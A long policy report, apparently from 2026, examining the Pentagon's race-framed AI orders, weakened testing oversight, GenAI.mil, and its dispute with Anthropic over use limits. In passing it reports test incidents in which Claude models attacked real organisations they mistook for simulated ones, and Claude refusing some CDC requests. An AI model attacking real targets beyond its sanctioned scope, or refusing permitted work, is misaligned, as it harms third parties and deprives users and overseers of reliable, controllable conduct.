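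Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches cheating before the cheater gains a lasting advantage. If a secret project could gain only a few months, which the other side could make up by copying or by resuming its own work, slow and incomplete inspections might be enough. But if a few weeks of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, almost no inspection would be fast enough, and Aschenbrenner would be right to expect treaties to fail.

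## What the race argument changes in defence ministries

Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to go faster, and nothing that Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 requires it to slow down. His January memorandum gives instructions, many with deadlines, based on the claim that military AI is a race. He issued two companion memoranda on the same day. One reorganises the Pentagon's main data system so that AI projects can use it more easily, according to a summary by AFACPO (2026), an Air Force acquisition office.

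### From the premise to the orders

The table sets out the main orders, using the Department of War's text of the memorandum for the first two columns.

| Hegseth's reason | His order | The check it shortens or removes |
|---|---|---|
| Models that are months or years old are not good enough | Put the newest models into use within 30 days of public release | Time for security approval and military tests |
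| "Speed wins" | Report monthly on how fast the lead projects deploy | None directly, but a pause for testing now counts against a project |
| Officials should weigh risks as they would in a war | Set up a monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements | The department's own rules on testing, certification, contracts and hiring |
| Data is useless if developers cannot get it | Justify any refusal of the AI office's data requests within seven days | The power of other offices to refuse or stall |
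| Tactics must change along with the technology | Review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | Commanders' freedom to leave AI out |
| Suppliers' policies may prevent lawful missions | Put "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days | Limits that suppliers set on their own products |
| Small teams beat bureaucratic process | Run seven lead projects, each under one leader, with a first demonstration within six months | Approval by committees |

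The 30-day order leaves very little time for checks. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official has to accept its security risks and grant it an authority to operate. Testers may also want to know how a new model handles military tasks that its developer never tried. Some faults take much longer than 30 days to find, like the January incident that Anthropic didn't discover until August. Hegseth could answer that old models have faults too, and that newer ones may behave better, as Mythos 5's successors did. For office work, withdrawing a faulty model quickly may matter more than delaying its introduction. That is less true of targeting, where the first mistake can kill people.

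The monthly speed reports discourage project leaders from running checks, because a leader who delays a release to fix a fault will report a worse figure that month. Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people use each system and of its "mission impact", and said future funding would depend mainly on these measures. A careful team could still do well if the Pentagon's AI office counts accuracy as part of mission impact, but if the office mostly counts users, a widely used chatbot would score well even if few people trust it.

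The Barrier Removal Board could have the widest effect. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, alongside contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive the realistic tests that Congress requires before a major weapon goes into full production, but most of the Pentagon's rules for AI are its own policies. One of them, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive already lets the deputy secretary waive most of these requirements in an urgent case, though not the legal review. The board meets every month and could make such waivers routine. The armed services have also repeated the message to their own leaders. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, tells every leader "to dismantle barriers".

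The order on exercises could deprive the Pentagon of information it needs. A unit can tell whether AI helps only if it has also tried the task without AI, and it needs to practise working without AI in case an enemy jams its network. Planners can still run exercises both ways, but they now have a financial reason to favour using AI.

Putting one person in charge of a project may improve oversight. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained in May 2025 that the Pentagon suffered from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Ender's Foundry, one of the seven lead projects, develops simulations, which could make tests faster and more realistic. Hegseth also wants failure to speed up learning, which is sensible if people write down what went wrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026)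 that the agencies it spoke to did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI.

### GenAI.mil

The best-known of the seven projects is GenAI.mil, which is meant for all three million Pentagon staff. It opened in December 2025, a month before the memorandum, so the memorandum can account for only part of its growth. The figures below come from Emil Michael, quoted by DefenseScoop (2026); the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*; Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*; Fortune (2026); and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

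| Date | Reported users |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 users of AI |
| February 2026 | more than 1 million |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| July 2026 | 1.7 million |
| End of August 2026 | 1.7 million |
| September 2026 | more than 2 million in one week |

The September figure is the most impressive because it covers a single week, while a total of unique users includes everyone who opened the platform only once. The starting figure is harder to interpret because some staff already had older military chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT.

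Much of the use of GenAI.mil seems to be office work. Staff write memos, slides and award recommendations with it, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, which also reports complaints about invented answers and possible data leaks. One defence official called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products", meaning tools that do not work together. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, which covers growth up to June, reports that the Pentagon had published no error rates or other measures of quality. The lack of such measures may not matter much yet, because a mistake in a job description does little harm. It will matter more if officials use the number of users as a reason to give the same models more dangerous work.

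Staff can also build their own AI agents on the platform. In April, Pentagon official Jake Glassman said they had made 100,000 within about two weeks (DefenseScoop, 2026). The figure was still "more than 100,000" in July. Many of these agents may be experiments that nobody uses any more, which would be normal for a new tool.

GenAI.mil also provides a rough test of the order to deploy models within 30 days. Hegseth announced in January that Grok would join the platform, and the Pentagon announced its partnership with OpenAI in February. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a launch date that slipped by almost two months. The Pentagon announced both services on 31 August. These dates suggest that adding a supplier still takes the Pentagon more than half a year. They do not prove that the 30-day order has failed, because connecting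 a new supplier takes more work than updating a model already on the platform.

Edwards reports that the Pentagon is trying out AI agents that do part of the paperwork for an authority to operate. This could save months without removing the check, as long as the official who accepts the risk reads what the agents have written.

### Testers and auditors

On 14 October 2026, GAO published a detailed account of the Pentagon's oversight of AI. It found that the division in charge of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for AI that is lawful, reliable and under proper human control, had filled only three of its ten posts by February. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A working council meant to coordinate this work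 did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months.

GAO also asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not match the department's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Finding risks is one purpose of a review, so this is not in itself a bad sign. Ten projects are too few to represent more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

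These findings are consistent with the worry that the Pentagon is moving faster than its own checks, but the problem predates the January memorandum. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, when Biden was still president. Pentagon officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI, which is itself partly safety work. They blamed the unfilled posts on a reorganisation. As early as 2022, GAO had found that the department had not clearly defined responsibilities for AI. Hegseth issued his orders under a weak system of oversight that he inherited and has done little to strengthen. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

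The office that tests major weapons under realistic conditions has lost more. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, saying some of its work was redundant. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The staff cuts came before the January memorandum, and Hegseth defended them as a way to save money, so they are weak evidence that race framing influences decisions. But they leave fewer people to examine the systems that his later orders are speeding up.

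GAO wants the Pentagon to fill the posts because responsible practices would help it adopt AI faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. An earlier GAO report, described in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, compared weapons testing with the methods of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start and test repeatedly on digital copies of the product. GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Its leaders therefore accept, at least on paper, that some testing saves time, and Hegseth's complaint about "blockers" is a fairer criticism of tests at the end of a project than of early ones.

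### What Congress proposed

In June 2026 the Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee proposed legal limits on military AI in its version of the annual defence policy bill for 2027. The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Besides setting limits, it would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but has never clearly defined them. The committee spelled out what an autonomous system would need:

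- operators who can supervise it and stop it
- a fail-safe that returns it to manual control
- enough data for its controllers to monitor it
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed forbidding its use in choosing nuclear targets as well, but the bill would not do this.

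The bill's most important effect might be to turn the directive's review of autonomous weapons from department policy into law, which the Barrier Removal Board could not waive. But it gives much of the testing to the office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, so the law could require tests that the office doesn't have the staff to carry out.

None of this was law by early December. A Senate motion to take up the bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a common text in late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a common text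 by 3 January 2027.

The limits would probably come back even then. Democrats will control both chambers in January, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. In September he, Coons and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the administration that they were increasingly worried it was putting AI adoption ahead of "effective governance". Democrats would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

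### The same department before 2025

The Pentagon's earlier record suggests that the idea of a race is not enough to make officials drop checks. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon warned that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI. In 2020, during Trump's first term, Defence Secretary Mark Esper still adopted five ethical principles, requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Biden's appointees added the six tenets in 2021 and a detailed plan in 2022. Greg Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said the new governing council showed that leaders took both speed and responsibility seriously, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*.

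In January 2023 the US Department of Defense updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In August it launched Replicator to counter China and promised to field thousands of drones within two years. Officials said the drones would have to comply with the directive.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI followed the same approach. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster so that the United States would keep its lead. A companion framework banned some uses, such as taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that clear rules would speed up adoption, because officials who are unsure what is allowed tend not to act.

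Both administrations believed that AI brings military power and that China was competing for it. They differed on premise 4. Biden's officials saw many checks as a way to go faster, while Hegseth sees them mostly as delays. The ethical principles and tenets still exist, but he has ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum.

The earlier safeguards had gaps. The directive never banned autonomous weapons, and officials could grant waivers under the 2024 framework. The tenets came in a memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, distinguishes that from a binding department instruction. The council also stopped meeting for months, so it offered no protection during that time, however good its principles were.

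### Britain and France

Britain's Ministry of Defence has also tried to speed up. When the government published its Strategic Defence Review in June 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised innovation "at a wartime pace". The ministry wants to make the army ten times more lethal and plans to spend £1 billion on a network that links sensors to weapons. Its main reasons are the threat from Russia and the lessons of the war in Ukraine, and it has not said that it must dominate AI.

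The ministry kept its checks while doing this. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets out five principles for military AI, and a directive from November 2024 requires each part of the ministry to have a senior officer who is accountable for the risks. These rules are fairly flexible, because they allow AI in weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement", which gives the officer in charge a good deal of discretion.

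France's government talks more like a competitor. In 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, set up an agency for military AI and said he wanted France to be first in Europe and among the top three in the world. But France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, a position that an earlier minister, Florence Parly, set out in 2019.

Both cases suggest that a defence ministry can hurry, and even aim for a place near the top, without treating its own tests as obstacles. They do not prove that the US could do the same without giving anything up. Neither country can hope to lead the world in AI, so neither has as much to gain from taking risks. Both also buy a lot of American technology and can wait to see what goes wrong. Published rules reveal little about practice, and GAO's findings in Washington are a good reason to be cautious about written principles in London and Paris.

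### Other explanations for the American orders

The war in Ukraine would have given any American defence secretary reasons to hurry. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields". Hegseth's demand for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" describes the contest between Russian and Ukrainian drone makers very well, and his planned Autonomous Warfare Command resembles Ukraine's separate drone branch. The Pentagon wants the command to exist by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

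The war in Ukraine does not show that three million staff need chatbots, or that suppliers should have no say in how the Pentagon uses their models. It also offers only limited support for handing decisions to machines. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, thinks the technology that lets drones operate with little or no human help still falls short of its promise (Defense Daily, *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*).

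Ideology explains one part of the memorandum much better than the race does. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth says that diversity programmes and "social ideology" have no place in the department. He bans models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and orders that benchmarks of objectivity become another main criterion for buying AI. This adds a test that every supplier has to pass, so a desire for speed cannot explain it. The same section contains the order on "any lawful use", which led to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. That order may owe as much to dislike of companies' ethical policies as to fear of China.

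Suppliers also have an interest in the orders. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $800 million in total. The orders favour the newest models, which helps companies that release one every few months, and they tie funding to use, which helps whichever company already has the most users. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Emil Michael promises to "match the velocity of America's AI industry", which makes the companies' pace the standard. But Hegseth also took away suppliers' power to limit military uses and told programme managers to buy systems with parts that other companies can replace. Suppliers would probably have left out both provisions if they had written the orders.

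Money and staff shortages provide a more ordinary explanation. Many civilians left the Pentagon in 2025 under a government resignation programme. Glassman called the result a crisis and presented GenAI.mil as part of the answer. An office that has lost a fifth of its staff may start using a chatbot for reasons unrelated to China. Officials also need money, and race language helps them ask for it. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds for the Autonomous Warfare Command depend on a reconciliation bill that may never pass. The Pentagon has nevertheless gone ahead. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memorandum set new deadlines for the command in early December.

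Race framing is the best explanation for the monthly speed reports and the 30-day order, since both make speed itself the goal. For the other orders, it was probably one cause among several. The framing may have mattered most as a justification. An official who wants to keep a test now has to explain why losing time to a rival is acceptable, whereas before 2025 more of the burden of explanation fell on whoever wanted to skip it.

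### The strike on a school in Iran

Planners used an AI targeting system to prepare the February 2026 strike in which the US mistook a girls' school in Iran for a military target. There is not yet enough evidence to link the system to the mistake, though critics of the Pentagon's haste see a connection.

The official findings are still unpublished, but the press reported in March that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and that the planners' information was out of date. If that is right, the AI might have repeated an old error, made it look more certain than it was, or had nothing to do with it. In any of these cases, a planner with a recent satellite photograph might have caught the mistake. Armies have also made such mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had picked the wrong building,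 and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

The January memorandum is also hard to blame, because Hegseth had signed it only weeks before and its lead projects did not have to give their first demonstrations until July. American targeting software goes back to Project Maven, which began in 2017. The 30-day order cannot explain why planners reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude in recent operations against Iran.

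Haste could still have contributed in another way, because people may rush their reviews when software suggests targets faster than they can check them, even if the software is old and well tested. The Pentagon had also begun in 2025 to cut the offices that help commanders avoid killing civilians, which would weaken the checks on any strike, with or without AI. To find out whether haste contributed, investigators would need to know what first put the building on the target list, how old the information was, how long people spent reviewing it and whether anyone had waived a rule. The Senate committee's bill would require autonomous and AI systems to keep some of these records.

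## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In a January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to get the newest models quickly and to include the term "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic would supply its models but would not accept that term, so the Pentagon had to choose between the models and the term. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and both sides accept most of them.

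### From trusted supplier to banned one

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and permitted offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system finds a target, decides that the rules allow an attack and launches it.

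In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael then exchanged draft contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as both essential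 and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, though he wanted the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six months. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

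### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A supply-chain risk is the danger that someone will tamper with a product in transit or in use. Congress worried that a global computer industry left military networks open to attack, so in 2010 it gave the Pentagon the power to exclude suppliers over this risk. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic is the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026).

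Hegseth used both the 2010 law and a similar one from 2018. The two laws differ in their wording and in which courts review decisions made under them, as the table shows. The table draws on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What counts as tampering | sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
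| Court | federal district court in California | federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling on Anthropic | unlawful (27 August 2026) | lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

These laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its sensitive systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Hegseth's announcement went beyond the laws by forbidding defence contractors to use Claude even in unrelated business, such as civilian airliners. Government lawyers conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

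The announcement still hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The publicity also brought it customers, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported a surge in consumer downloads.

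### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court within three weeks and ruled most of them illegal in August. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It did not want judges managing military technology during a war for the sake of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation.

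The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic might tamper with Claude. Michael had written that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see, alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model before delivery. Lin found no real basis for this fear. The D.C. Circuit found it reasonable, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of values and because Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

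The government's main example was Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The government also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit thought such a dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

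The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Tests miss some faults, and no developer can fully explain what training has put into a model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

Both courts also used the timing of events to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any Pentagon work, and concluded that its refusal of a contract term must have caused the exclusion, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin concluded that the publicity was the cause, because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits for years and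 threatened the company only after their dispute reached the press.

The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government's position in the same statement. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation is better evidence. In it, he lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk, which supports Lin, but he also lists the contract terms.

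Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, arguing that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Henderson's reading fits the purpose of these laws better, since a saboteur would not disclose his plans in a contract, though the majority can point to the 2018 law's broad wording.

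### Removing Claude while adopting Mythos

Lin never required the Pentagon to use Claude, so the removal went ahead. In March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only she could grant exceptions, and only for vital work that had no alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors passed the order on to their suppliers, as the drone maker General Atomics did in *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026).

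On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 September. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that this deadline was almost a month earlier than the Pentagon's own. Mayer Brown found that offices within the same agency were asking contractors to certify materially different things, so a company could meet one office's requirements but not another's.

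By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A spokesperson later confirmed that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

In April, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, according to news reports that Lin cites. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it was adopting an Anthropic product while the rest of the department was removing them. The spokesperson mentioned no exception for the NSA, so it is unclear whether the agency still uses Mythos.

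On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) ("Anthropic's Claude enters US government cloud, immediately finds 129,000 flaws") reported that approved cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could now use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's government cloud. Two days later, Trump's AI task force met Anthropic and five other companies to discuss a safety accord they had all signed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

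Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing seems likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban stands.

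### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case is based on democracy and reliability. Voters elect and can remove the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes rifles does not choose the battles in which soldiers fire them, and an army whose suppliers each had their own list of forbidden missions would have to check those lists before every operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could accept that requirement while under missile attack. The argument was especially strong in February, when Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified cloud, so a refusal by Anthropic left the military with no substitute.

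Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had based the limits on its understanding of how its models fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably. An aircraft maker that knows a wing will break above a certain speed should say so, even if the law lets pilots fly faster. The test incidents of 2026, in which Claude models attacked real organisations that they mistook for simulated ones, make this warning more convincing. Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. For example, American agencies can often buy data about people's movements without a warrant, and AI could combine it into a profile of almost everyone. A company may reasonably decline to help with that, just as an engineer may decline to work on weapons.

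These two positions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. If neither side will change its terms, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere and Anthropic can accept the lost business. Lin agreed that the department is free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. The disagreement is over what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. A supplier can lose one contract and still refuse the next unreasonable demand, but it may not dare to if it risks losing most of its defence customers.

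Congress could settle much of this dispute by setting the limits itself, which would address the complaint that an unelected executive is making the rules. The Senate committee's bill would set some limits on autonomous weapons, but it is not yet law.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban. Altman said it contained prohibitions similar to those Anthropic had wanted, according to Mint's *US defence contractors are removing Anthropic's AI*. But the part OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes. It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

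In practice, the two companies' limits on weapons differ in who can change them. If Hegseth relaxed Directive 3000.09, which is only department policy, OpenAI's limit would relax too, while Anthropic's would not have changed. OpenAI also kept its own technical safeguards. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed these as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

xAI accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems in February, before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly followed in April. Its contract is said to state that its models are not meant for mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no power to veto lawful operations. By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's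 Claude* (2026).

### Speed or control

If the Pentagon had put speed first, it would probably have kept Claude on the terms it had accepted for two years. In Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, people familiar with the matter said Claude was working well and had become central to American operations against Iran, and the researcher Lauren Kahn said removing it would be "painful for all involved". Removing it took about seven months, near the low end of Michael's own estimate of the American lead over China. The Pentagon did not lose all of that time, since it was bringing in other models as it went, but its engineers spent part of the year replacing something that already worked.

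Mythos gives a better idea of what the Pentagon is missing. According to unwire.hk, the consulting firm Booz Allen says one analyst used an early version to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Organisations in Anthropic's trial programme counted at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, though Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

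The Pentagon's best answer is that a model only speeds up operations if commanders can count on it, and that an army whose plans depend on a supplier's permission may have to stop at a critical moment. Having several suppliers also protects the Pentagon if one fails. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any single AI company. These are good reasons to add Anthropic's rivals to the classified network, but weaker reasons to ban Claude from tasks Anthropic had no objection to, such as summarising intelligence or looking for flaws in software.

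The Pentagon also said that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal or against its own rules, CBS News reported. If so, the limits would have barely restricted it in practice. The claim is more plausible for mass surveillance than for autonomous weapons, which the directive permits after review. In either case, the Pentagon put control over use ahead of speed, giving up a model it valued to establish that a supplier may not set such limits.

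Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or a race in his announcement. Anthropic's supporters have made the race argument. In October, 17 former officials, including Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, told the D.C. Circuit that the exclusion could cut the government off from advanced AI such as Mythos while it competes with China. They also warned that developers would stop setting safeguards if any limit the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. How much the exclusion has slowed the government depends on how well the replacements do Claude's old work on classified systems, which outsiders cannot test.

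## What the race argument changes in civilian regulation

In debates over civilian AI rules, officials and companies often mention China, usually to argue that a rule would slow American developers and let Chinese ones catch up. Five decisions between 2024 and 2026, and a voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026, show how much this argument affects policy.

### California's safety bill

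In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have been the first American law to require developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which gives any governor a reason to listen to them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The warnings about China may have increased opposition to SB 1047, but nothing Newsom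 wrote suggests that they led him to veto it.

### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies share the safety test results of their most capable models with the government before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, then said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

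Trump had decided to repeal Biden's AI order long before R1 came out, so R1 cannot explain the decision. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The order was also one of 78 Biden-era actions that Trump revoked with a single signature. Sacks's claim that the order had held companies back is doubtful. It required developers to report on their models but not to get permission to release them, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 while the order was in force.

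### The action plan of 2025

The White House's July 2025 action plan, *Winning the Race*, relies on the race argument more openly than any of the other decisions. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and getting government agencies to buy more AI.

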